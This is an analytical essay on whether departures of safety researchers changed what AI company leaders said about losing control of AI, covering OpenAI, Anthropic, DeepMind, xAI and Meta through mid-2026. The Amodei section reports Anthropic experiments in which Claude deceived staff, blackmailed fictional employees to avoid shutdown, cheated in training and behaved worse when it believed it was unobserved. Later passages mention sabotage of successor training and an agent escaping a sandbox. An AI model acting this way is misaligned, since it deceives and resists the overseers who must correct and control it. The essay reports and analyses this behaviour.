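Brundage complained in October 2024 that the limits on his publications had "become too much". Obsolete's *End of an Era* took his careful wording as a hint of larger frustrations. That may be right, but he gave no example of OpenAI blocking a warning about losing control of AI. He also still hoped to publish a paper with the company on how to define levels of AI. Tension over publications also predated the 2024 departures. According to Fortune, Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper she published while she was a director. In Brundage's case, the limits on publishing helped cause the departure, whereas the departure explanation requires departures to affect what leaders say.

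Brundage and Altman also disagreed about China. In his resignation post, Brundage wrote that treating AI as a race between democratic and autocratic countries made developers more likely to cut corners on safety. He wanted the two sides to cooperate. Obsolete described this as a break with Altman, who favoured competition. In testimony seven months later, Altman took the position Brundage had argued against, but if he already held that view in 2024, having Brundage as an adviser had not changed it.

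A clearer case came in March 2025, after OpenAI published a post called "How we think about safety and alignment". The company wrote that it now expected AGI to arrive through continuous progress rather than a sudden leap. It would therefore rely on "iterative deployment", releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards. OpenAI argued that someone who expected a sudden leap would treat today's systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It said it had made this mistake in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model it at first withheld for fear of misuse.

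Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, said this account was wrong. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, so the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said none of the caution had depended on a belief in sudden leaps. Nolan (2025) reported the dispute in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

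The two accounts of GPT-2 lead to different attitudes towards warnings. If the caution of 2019 came from a mistaken theory, the people who urge caution today may be making the same mistake, and OpenAI can wait for evidence before it listens to them. Brundage thought the post was setting up this burden of proof, under which concerns would count as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

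Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned the theory of gradual progress itself. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with small changes, but that some of OpenAI's future systems might differ a lot from its earlier ones. If people lost control of a system because of an ability its predecessors lacked, experience with those predecessors would give little warning.

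Brundage also wrote that if he were still at OpenAI, he "would be asking why this blog post was written the way it was". This is the evidence from these years that best fits the departure explanation, because a former employee identified a specific public text he would have challenged from inside. His statement doesn't show that he would have succeeded, since Soares's objections to Altman's draft in 2023 had changed little beyond the wording. Leaving also allowed Brundage to object publicly, and Fortune reported his objection.

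The post is also evidence for the other side. Brundage praised most of it, and OpenAI was still publishing its views on alignment, and still using that word, ten months after it dissolved the Superalignment team. The company also published a "model spec", a document on how it wants its models to behave, and cited it to senators as an account of how it engineers safety. Subjects that Altman left out of his testimony could still appear in documents that mainly specialists read.

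The best-documented complaint about advocacy concerned jobs. In late 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing economic research with unwelcome results. At least two members of the economic research team had quit over this, according to four sources described in Futurism's *Closed Book*. One, Tom Cunningham, went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was in effect becoming an advocacy arm for the company. The team's recent work included a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

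An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the team studied where benefits were emerging and where "societal impacts or disruptions may arise", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, also sent staff a memo soon after Cunningham left. The finding about time saved may be accurate, but it does not settle the dispute, because Cunningham's charge was about what the team was not publishing, which outsiders cannot easily check.

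The economists had moved under Chatterji when Brundage resigned and OpenAI closed his group, and Chatterji reported to Lehane, according to Gizmodo. So Brundage's departure led, through a reorganisation, to a research team working under the executive in charge of the company's political relations, and within about a year members of that team were complaining about advocacy. The move may not have caused the complaints, because Brundage had found OpenAI's review of publications too restrictive while the economists still worked for him. OpenAI might also treat research on jobs differently from research on alignment. Bad news about jobs could hurt the company with customers and politicians straight away, whereas a technical paper on alignment might worry few people outside the field.

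## 2021 to January 2026: where leavers went and how other companies' leaders spoke

Most of the people who left OpenAI over safety kept working on the dangers of AI elsewhere. If such people affect what executives say, leaders of the companies they joined should have become more outspoken about losing control of AI, or at least no less so. Anthropic is the obvious company to check, since an earlier group of leavers founded it and it hired several of the later ones.

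### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020, as did his sister Daniela, the vice president of safety and policy. At least nine other employees joined them at Anthropic, which raised $124 million in its first big funding round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

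Amodei explained why his group had left OpenAI in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. His group had noticed that AI systems got better at all kinds of tasks with more data and computing power, and expected this to continue. OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed. But the group also thought that such systems would be hard to predict and control, and did not feel that the leaders took this seriously. According to The Decoder, Amodei said in another interview that he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity and had not left over technical disagreements.

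The Decoder, drawing on the journalist Keach Hagey, gave a less flattering account, in which Amodei and Brockman struggled over the language model projects. Amodei apparently tried to minimise Brockman's influence on them, and he repeatedly felt sidelined, once from a meeting with Barack Obama. He may well have left for both reasons, but he now runs a competitor, so he has an interest in emphasising the principled one.

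This early walkout fits poorly with the departure explanation. OpenAI lost its heads of research and of safety and policy, and in 2021 also Paul Christiano, who had led its alignment research. Two years later its leaders published their bluntest warnings. One possible reply is that OpenAI had filled the gap, since Leike joined in 2021 and co-wrote one of those warnings. That seems fair, but then we can predict little from the number of resignations unless we also know whom the company hired afterwards.

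### Where the later leavers went

Leike joined Anthropic about two weeks after he resigned. He wrote that he would "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, according to Fortune (2024). These had been the Superalignment team's main subjects, and several of its former members followed him, so much of the programme moved to a competitor.

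John Schulman became the scientific lead of OpenAI's alignment work after Leike left, but less than three months later he joined Anthropic too. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research. He denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment, and wrote that its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", according to *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* (Goldman, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with what Leike and Kahn's sources said about computing power. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause by then, but Schulman, a co-founder, might still have wanted to leave on good terms. He left Anthropic after about five months, and Goldman could not establish why.

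| Who | Left OpenAI | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Dario and Daniela Amodei, and at least nine others | Around the end of 2020 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | 2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center, then joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 |
| Jade Leung | 2023 | The British government's AI Safety Institute |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts |
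| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Mira Murati's start-up |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies |
| Lilian Weng | November 2024 | Murati's start-up, then OpenAI again in July 2026 |

Alignment researchers tended to go to Anthropic, while policy and governance staff tended to go to nonprofits and governments, where AI companies' chief executives did not have to show them drafts. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thanked six people in *Governance of superintelligence*, including Leung, Brundage, Schulman and Helen Toner. These four had all left OpenAI or its board by the end of 2024, and only Schulman went to another AI company. OpenAI therefore lost most of the known reviewers of one of its main warnings.

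Weng returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether this counts as regaining a safety researcher, because OpenAI might want her to speed up that process, make it safer, or both.

Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with two partners. The company planned to make a safe superintelligence and nothing else, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. By March 2025 it had about 20 employees, no revenue and a valuation of $30 billion. Investors were mostly paying for Sutskever's reputation, but his view that superintelligence might be dangerous clearly did not put them off. Executives who believe that blunt warnings scare away investors may be wrong, at least when the person giving the warnings is famous enough.

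Sutskever, whose exit is most often blamed for OpenAI's silence, rarely spoke in public after that. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once AI started to feel powerful. He expected leaders to change their minds because of new evidence of what the systems could do, whoever was advising them.

*OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported an analysis of staff movements by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which also favoured Anthropic. OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

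These figures cover engineers in general, and some probably moved because Anthropic's models were popular with programmers. If SignalFire compared the number of moves in each direction, the figures may also partly reflect company size. For example, if OpenAI had 1,500 engineers and Anthropic had 500, and 2% of each group moved to the other company every year, 30 would go to Anthropic and 10 to OpenAI. That is a ratio of 3 to 1, even though neither company was more attractive. Size alone is unlikely to produce a ratio of 8 to 1.

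Nolan wrote that DeepMind reportedly used noncompete clauses that kept some researchers from joining a competitor for 6 to 12 months, on full pay. Such clauses weaken the threat of leaving, much as OpenAI's exit contracts did, because a researcher who leaves may have to wait up to a year to have any influence at a competitor.

### What Dario Amodei said

Anthropic arguably had the highest concentration of alignment researchers, so if departures explain how leaders talk about losing control of AI, Amodei should have kept warning about it. He did, but inconsistently, and at times he sounded much like Altman.

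In October 2024, five months after Leike joined Anthropic, Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay on the benefits of AI. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and also wrote hopefully about mental health, poverty, government and work. Altman had published his own optimistic essay, "The Intelligence Age", less than three weeks earlier. Scoring only these two essays would suggest that both leaders had lost interest in the dangers of AI, even though OpenAI had just lost a team of alignment researchers and Anthropic had just hired several of them.

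The difference is that Amodei framed the essay as an exception he felt he had to explain. He began by saying that he thought and talked a lot about risks, and that he and Anthropic would probably go on doing so. He described those risks as the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future.

A few months later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, the moderator asked Amodei at what level of Anthropic's safety scale the risk became existential. He named the next level up, at which a model could help an unskilled person make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. He thought this might raise the number of people able to do such things from tens of thousands to tens of millions. He also defended limits on chip exports to China. He said that developers "grow" models more than they build them, and that controlling them is very difficult, but with an audience interested in national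 security, he mostly discussed what people might do with AI. Altman adapted to his listeners in the same way when he spoke to senators, so a leader can change the subject for an audience like this without having lost safety staff.

Amodei's stated odds of a catastrophe changed less than the topics he spoke about. In 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%, and in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Both figures include misuse by people as well as loss of control.

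Amodei returned to loss of control on 26 January 2026, in a text of about 20,000 words (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagined a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027. A national security adviser would have five worries about this country:

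1. It might have goals of its own and try to dominate the world. Amodei called these "autonomy risks", and they include loss of control.
2. Terrorists might hire its citizens to cause destruction.
3. A dictator or company might use it to seize power.
4. It might put huge numbers of people out of work or concentrate wealth.
5. The speed of change might be destabilising in ways that nobody had foreseen.

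On autonomy, Amodei sought a middle position. He rejected the view that training AI to follow instructions keeps it from becoming dangerous, since models had already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. He also rejected the argument that, because power is useful for almost any goal, a model trained to pursue many goals will inevitably learn to seek power in general. He said this assumes a model with one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text.

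His own version, which needs fewer assumptions, is that models behave strangely for many reasons and that some of this behaviour will be persistent, focused and destructive. A model might, for example, imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction or decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals. The harm models could do grows as they become more capable. He concluded that misalignment was a real risk, but neither inevitable nor even probable on theoretical grounds alone.

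Amodei supported this with Anthropic's own tests:

- Claude deceived and undermined Anthropic's staff after researchers gave it training data suggesting that the company was evil.
- When researchers told Claude that they would shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Models from other companies often did the same.
- Claude cheated in training after its instructions told it not to, seemed to conclude that it was a "bad person", and then behaved destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved this by telling Claude that it was allowed to cheat.
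- When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was testing it, it behaved worse.

The last result matters because companies rely on tests before release, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already recognised some of Anthropic's tests.

Safety researchers designed these experiments, so the essay is a good example of how they can influence what a chief executive says without editing it. Amodei might have been just as worried without the experiments, but he would have had much less to say. This is the best evidence from any of the four companies for the mechanism behind the departure explanation. It supports equally well the view that findings change what leaders say, because any executive could have cited Anthropic's results once they were published.

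Amodei also gave a political reason for the quieter years. He wrote that worry about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and made a backlash inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, he wrote, AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions, although real danger was "considerably closer" than in 2023. He thought competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on autonomy risks, and he wanted laws to help, starting with transparency rules. This explanation, from someone with inside knowledge of two of the companies, is close to a common-cause one and does not involve resignations.

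### Did the researchers make Amodei more alarmed?

Amodei was worried about AI before any of these researchers worked for him, and he left OpenAI partly for that reason. His reputation helped him recruit. In May 2024, Fortune suggested that distrust of Altman might be helping Anthropic attract researchers, and Nolan thought Anthropic's commitment to safety had drawn some top engineers. A chief executive who warns about AI therefore attracts staff who are worried about it, so a strong safety team may be a result of the warnings.

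Four days before Amodei's essay, Leike, the best-known recruit, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable" and that he had been optimistic for some time. He was not pushing for more alarm, though he acknowledged worrying signs in earlier models, such as o3, an OpenAI model that "lies a lot". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he later added that being solvable did not mean the problem was solved, and that people still had to do the work. Leike and Amodei held similar views that month, but their texts do not show whether one had persuaded the other.

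People more worried than Amodei thought he had said too little. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the phrase "autonomy risks" plays down the central danger, and that Amodei had used words such as "quasi-religious" to dismiss people more worried than he was. He also objected that Amodei considered AI only up to the level of a "country of geniuses", as if progress would then mostly stop. I think this last objection is the most serious, because the Superalignment team had set out to solve the problem of controlling systems far beyond that level.

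### Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton

Google's best-known departure was that of Geoffrey Hinton, who was not a safety researcher. He announced at the start of May 2023 that he had left after a decade. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted responsibly. He had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 years away, but he no longer did.

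Hinton became far more outspoken after he left Google, and Google's leaders also kept speaking about the risks of AI. Demis Hassabis signed the statement on extinction that same month. In October 2023 he told The Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that his two main worries were people misusing AI and whether people could keep control of more autonomous systems. At Davos in January 2026 he said that a slightly slower pace of progress would be better for society.

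DeepMind kept a substantial group working on the problem throughout. In August 2024 its AGI safety and alignment researchers reported that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled in under two years. Steady warnings alongside a growing team fit the departure explanation. But Hassabis, like Amodei, had worried about the subject for years, and so had Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him. Google's size also makes it unclear whose words to count. Sundar Pichai, who runs the whole company, did not sign the statement on extinction.

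### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk warned about AI long before he founded xAI in 2023. That March he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% to 20%, and he supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI opposed. In February 2025 he again put the chance at about 20%.

Musk did not have a large safety team to prompt his warnings. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. In January 2026, CNN reported that xAI's safety team, already small compared with its competitors' teams, had recently lost several people. A chief executive can evidently keep warning of catastrophe without many safety researchers. This counts against any version of the departure explanation in which leaders depend on staff to raise the subject.

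Musk sounded more resigned at the launch of Grok 4 than he had in 2023, when he wanted a pause, but by then he had his own AI company to finance. He said at the launch that AI would probably be good for humanity, and that if it was not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. He was also suing OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, so he had a legal reason to keep talking about danger.

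Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI group. The team had worked mainly on problems such as unfair treatment by algorithms, so its members were unlikely to have pressed executives about losing control of AI. Meta's leaders had not been warning about that risk before the breakup. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", which was mild but expressed more concern than LeCun had.

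LeCun, who argued against warnings about losing control of AI, left in November 2025 to start his own company. The departure of a sceptic like him could make a company's leaders more willing to talk about that risk.

### Why four companies make a weak test

| Company | Staff working on loss of control | What its leader said up to January 2026 | Fit with the departure explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
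| Anthropic | Strong, with recruits from OpenAI | Amodei kept warning, with pauses | Good, but his worry came before the staff |
| Google DeepMind | Growing | Hassabis regularly raised control | Good, with the same problem |
| xAI | Reportedly few | Musk kept predicting possible catastrophe | Poor |
| Meta | Little sign of any before or after the 2023 breakup | LeCun dismissed the danger; Zuckerberg seldom raised it | Uninformative, since there were no warnings to lose |

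Only Meta's leaders were consistently quiet about losing control of AI. If Anthropic and DeepMind count as strongly staffed and xAI and Meta as weakly staffed, Meta fits the departure explanation, which predicts that the quiet company will be a weakly staffed one. But if staffing made no difference and each of the four companies was equally likely to be the quiet one, there would still be a 50% chance of this result.

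Adding OpenAI helps only a little. Counting it as both weakly staffed and quiet after May 2024 is debatable, because Altman put alignment first in "The Gentle Singularity". If it does count as both, three of the ten possible pairs of quiet companies consist entirely of weakly staffed ones, so chance alone would produce a match 30% of the time.

Departures from one company can also affect another. If ten alignment researchers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI loses ten and Anthropic gains ten. Comparing what the two companies' leaders say afterwards would exaggerate the effect of OpenAI's loss, because part of any difference would come from Anthropic's gain.

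The companies also differ in their founders and markets. Amodei started his company because he was worried about safety, and he sells mainly to businesses, which may prefer a cautious supplier. Zuckerberg makes most of his money from advertising. A parent company pays for Hassabis's research. Musk has his own fortune and is involved in a lawsuit. Any of these differences could affect whom a company hires and what its leader says.

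Comparing one leader's statements over time avoids some of these problems. Amodei wrote about cures for disease in October 2024, talked about weapons and China in early 2025, and listed autonomy risks first in January 2026. He had a strong alignment team all three times, so a shortage of safety staff cannot explain why he stressed loss of control only in 2026.

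## January to June 2026: another round of resignations and closed teams

On Monday 9 February 2026, two weeks after Amodei published his long essay on the dangers of AI, Mrinank Sharma, a safety lead at Amodei's company, posted a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same day, and by Wednesday it was public that OpenAI had closed a team with "alignment" in its name. The complaints were quite different from those of May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, although the headlines looked similar.

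### The second week of February

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since early 2025. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, listed his main work there: the causes of sycophancy (models' habit of telling users what they want to hear), defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first AI safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Most of this work concerns what people might do with AI or how a chatbot treats its users.

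In his letter, he described a wider peril that came "not just from AI, or bioweapons, but from a whole series of interconnected crises", as The American Bazaar quoted it. He came closest to criticising Anthropic when he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not tie the remark to any particular decision. He was proud of his work and planned to take a degree in poetry and practise "courageous speech", according to Elliott, writing for the British radio station LBC.

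Hitzig gave much more specific reasons for leaving. She had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, guiding safety policies and shaping how the company built and priced its models, and she left on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that her New York Times essay was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit". She worried that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and Futurism quoted her as writing that advertising built on those conversations "creates a potential for manipulating users". She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, since AI is expensive to run, but she argued that Facebook had also promised its users control over their data and that those promises weakened as advertising revenue grew.

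Hitzig had joined OpenAI because she believed she could "help the people building AI get ahead of the problems", according to Madhyamam's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of Facebook-style drift*, but she felt that the company had stopped asking the questions she came to answer. In her account, the danger comes from the AI's owner, and the AI does what the owner wants. So unless she also raised loss of control privately, OpenAI can't have lost someone who was pressing the subject when she left. Her departure does support the idea that OpenAI's priorities were changing because of the need for revenue, one of the pressures in the common-cause explanation.

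The closed team was Mission Alignment. Altman had announced it on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving, and put Joshua Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken it up in the preceding weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. The "alignment" in its name referred to the company's alignment with its stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The team promoted that mission to staff and the public and worked to keep internal operations consistent with it. OpenAI called the team a "support function" and the change routine, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*.

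That reply is fair about the alignment of AI systems, because seven people explaining a mission cannot do the work of a research laboratory. It is less convincing about influence, because Brundage was handing some of his projects to this team when he left in 2024. OpenAI had now closed both the AGI Readiness team and the team that took over part of its work.

Achiam stayed, with the new title of chief futurist and one named colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet. He wrote in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* that he would study "how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond" and try to spot early what might go wrong. His examples were 3D-printed guns, satellite images and competition between countries. He did not mention AI that resists correction, although he had started at OpenAI as a safety researcher. The piece appeared in a newsletter that OpenAI's Global Affairs group aimed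 at readers in Washington, which may explain his choice of examples. He had also just written a paper on international security with colleagues including Anna Makanju, one of the six people whom Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thanked in *Governance of superintelligence*, so at least one reviewer of the 2023 warnings was still at OpenAI.

xAI was losing people too. CNN had reported in January that several had left its small safety team, and Tech Brew included the company in its count of loud resignations. A head count doesn't show whether the leavers objected to the way xAI handled danger or simply had better offers.

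Reporters tended to group these events together. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* placed Sharma in "a wave of departures over safety risks and ethical dilemmas". Business Today (2026) called him Anthropic's "head of AI safety", though he led one research team. Gizmodo also grouped the week's exits, but it preferred Hitzig's focus on a "real and imminent" problem to the "vague, unnamed crisis" in Sharma's letter.

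The grouping affects any test of the departure explanation that relies on counting exits. A tally of "safety" exits for that week would include Sharma, Hitzig and perhaps all seven members of Mission Alignment, for a total of up to nine. Sharma and Hitzig resigned, but neither gave misaligned AI as the main reason, and the other seven had only changed teams. Achiam, who had the best claim among them to have influenced what Altman said about AGI, still worked at OpenAI.

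### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The most important change of the month was Anthropic's rewrite, on 24 February, of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it had published in 2023 for handling catastrophic risks. Under the old rules, if a model reached a certain ability, such as giving real help with biological weapons, Anthropic could not go further until stricter safeguards were in place. It had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

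Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are in the second group, and of those it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to act in three situations:

- If it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
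- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will match them, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The list leaves out a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic wanted to prepare for. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

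The old promise had exceptions too. Williams and Freund noted that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They wrote that, in practice, Anthropic had moved from strict rules it might relax to looser rules it might tighten. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

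Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons in its announcement. First, test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had judged that its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible".

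Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that dropped Anthropic's promise, had helped to invent such policies in 2023 with METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. His role counts against the departure explanation, which would be stronger if Anthropic had dropped the promise because its safety staff had lost influence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, Karnofsky (2026) said that he had pushed for the change for about a year, took significant responsibility for it and was excited about the result. He thought the old policy had improved Anthropic's defences against people who trick its models into helping with weapons, but had begun to distort the company's judgement about risk. Under the old policy, crossing the next thresholds would have required protection against state-backed thieves, which he saw no plausible way to achieve within two years without stopping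 work, possibly for years.

Williams and Freund described the same problem as a choice among three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, but it thought it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and say so. They disliked the change at first but came to favor the third option, partly because Anthropic would now publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

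Critics were angrier about what Anthropic had led people to believe about its earlier policy than about the new text. One wrote in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy was a binding commitment. Another said that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

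These complaints show what some employees used to believe, but they aren't evidence that employees objected in February. Anthropic's policy also promises staff an anonymous way to report breaches and bars contracts that would stop departing employees from raising safety concerns, so silence there is somewhat more informative than silence at OpenAI was before May 2024. It still doesn't mean that employees agreed, since a commenter raised another possible reason for it, the money that people at Anthropic stood to make when the company sold shares to the public.

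Sharma had left 15 days earlier. His line about values and actions could refer to the coming rewrite, which he may well have known about, but he didn't mention it. The rewrite had been under way for so long that his exit cannot have caused it.

Anthropic's language about loss of control became more explicit in the same document. The new policy has a category for "high-stakes sabotage", in which AI systems that a company relies on heavily could manipulate how it trains their successors, or the evidence it uses to judge their safety. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that this will not happen. The rewrite, led by one of Anthropic's own safety specialists, therefore added to the company's warnings but dropped an earlier promise, which a count of warnings alone would not show.

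### Testimony from Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. The witnesses testified under oath and were cross-examined, which makes their accounts more valuable than the anonymous interviews behind much of the reporting on 2024. But each side called witnesses who helped its case, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, limited what the trial covered. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", she told the lawyers, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Readers therefore can't infer what a witness thought about losing control of AI from how little the witness said about it.

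Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after it closed the AGI Readiness team, gave the testimony most relevant to the influence of safety staff. She said that when she joined, it was "common for people to talk about AGI and safety issues", and that over time OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization". NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* also reported her account that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through Bing before a safety board had evaluated it. Her account supports the one specific allegation Kokotajlo made in 2024, which Microsoft denied at the time.

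Campbell was describing conversation among colleagues, and her account suggests that the change was gradual, not a sudden result of particular people leaving. That fits OpenAI's rapid hiring for other work, which made AGI safety staff a smaller share of the company. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, presumably expecting her to say that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. But according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, her team worried particularly about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control too much AI. A safety team could therefore lose influence at OpenAI without much argument there about misaligned machines.

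Achiam testified about February 2018, when Musk was leaving OpenAI's board. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Musk told a meeting of 50 to 60 employees that Tesla would compete with OpenAI for engineers, and that Achiam, then a young safety researcher, challenged Musk's hurried plan for reaching AGI. Musk called him a "jackass", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). There is no sign that Achiam changed Musk's mind, but he kept his job for the next eight years, and in 2026 he was appearing on stage with the chief executive. Challenging Musk was safer than challenging Altman would have been, because Musk was already leaving.

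Musk presented himself as the defender of safety in his testimony against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's worries "seemed to sharpen whenever someone else had the wheel", as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) put it. Musk also admitted that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. The name may only have confused him, since most companies call these documents system cards or model cards. But if he didn't know the documents, it is unlikely that his safety staff were the source of the warnings he had been giving for years.

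The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not need to know who drafted Altman's speeches, and neither the verdict nor the testimony reveals it.

### What OpenAI's leaders said from February to June

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Who wrote or spoke | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Introduction of the chief futurist | Achiam | Not mentioned |
| 6 April | "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" | OpenAI researchers and policy staff | Named as one of several serious risks |
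| 6 April | Discussion on OpenAI's forum | Altman, Achiam and the researcher Adrien Ecoffet | Alignment still necessary, but no longer enough |
| 12 May | Testimony in Musk's case | Altman | Spoke of which people should control AGI |

OpenAI's April paper is the clearest statement of the half-year about losing control of AI. Goldman (2026) reported that in its 13 pages OpenAI proposed changes to taxes, benefits and working hours to prepare for superintelligence, and that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI also warned of economic disruption, misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and "the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems", and added that without effective mitigation "people will be harmed". Crews (2026) quoted that passage at the top of *Welcome to the Machine*, a pamphlet from a free-market think tank that attacks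 plans to control AI. OpenAI published the warning five months before its agent escaped a sandbox in September, so the escape can't explain it, though it may explain later and louder warnings.

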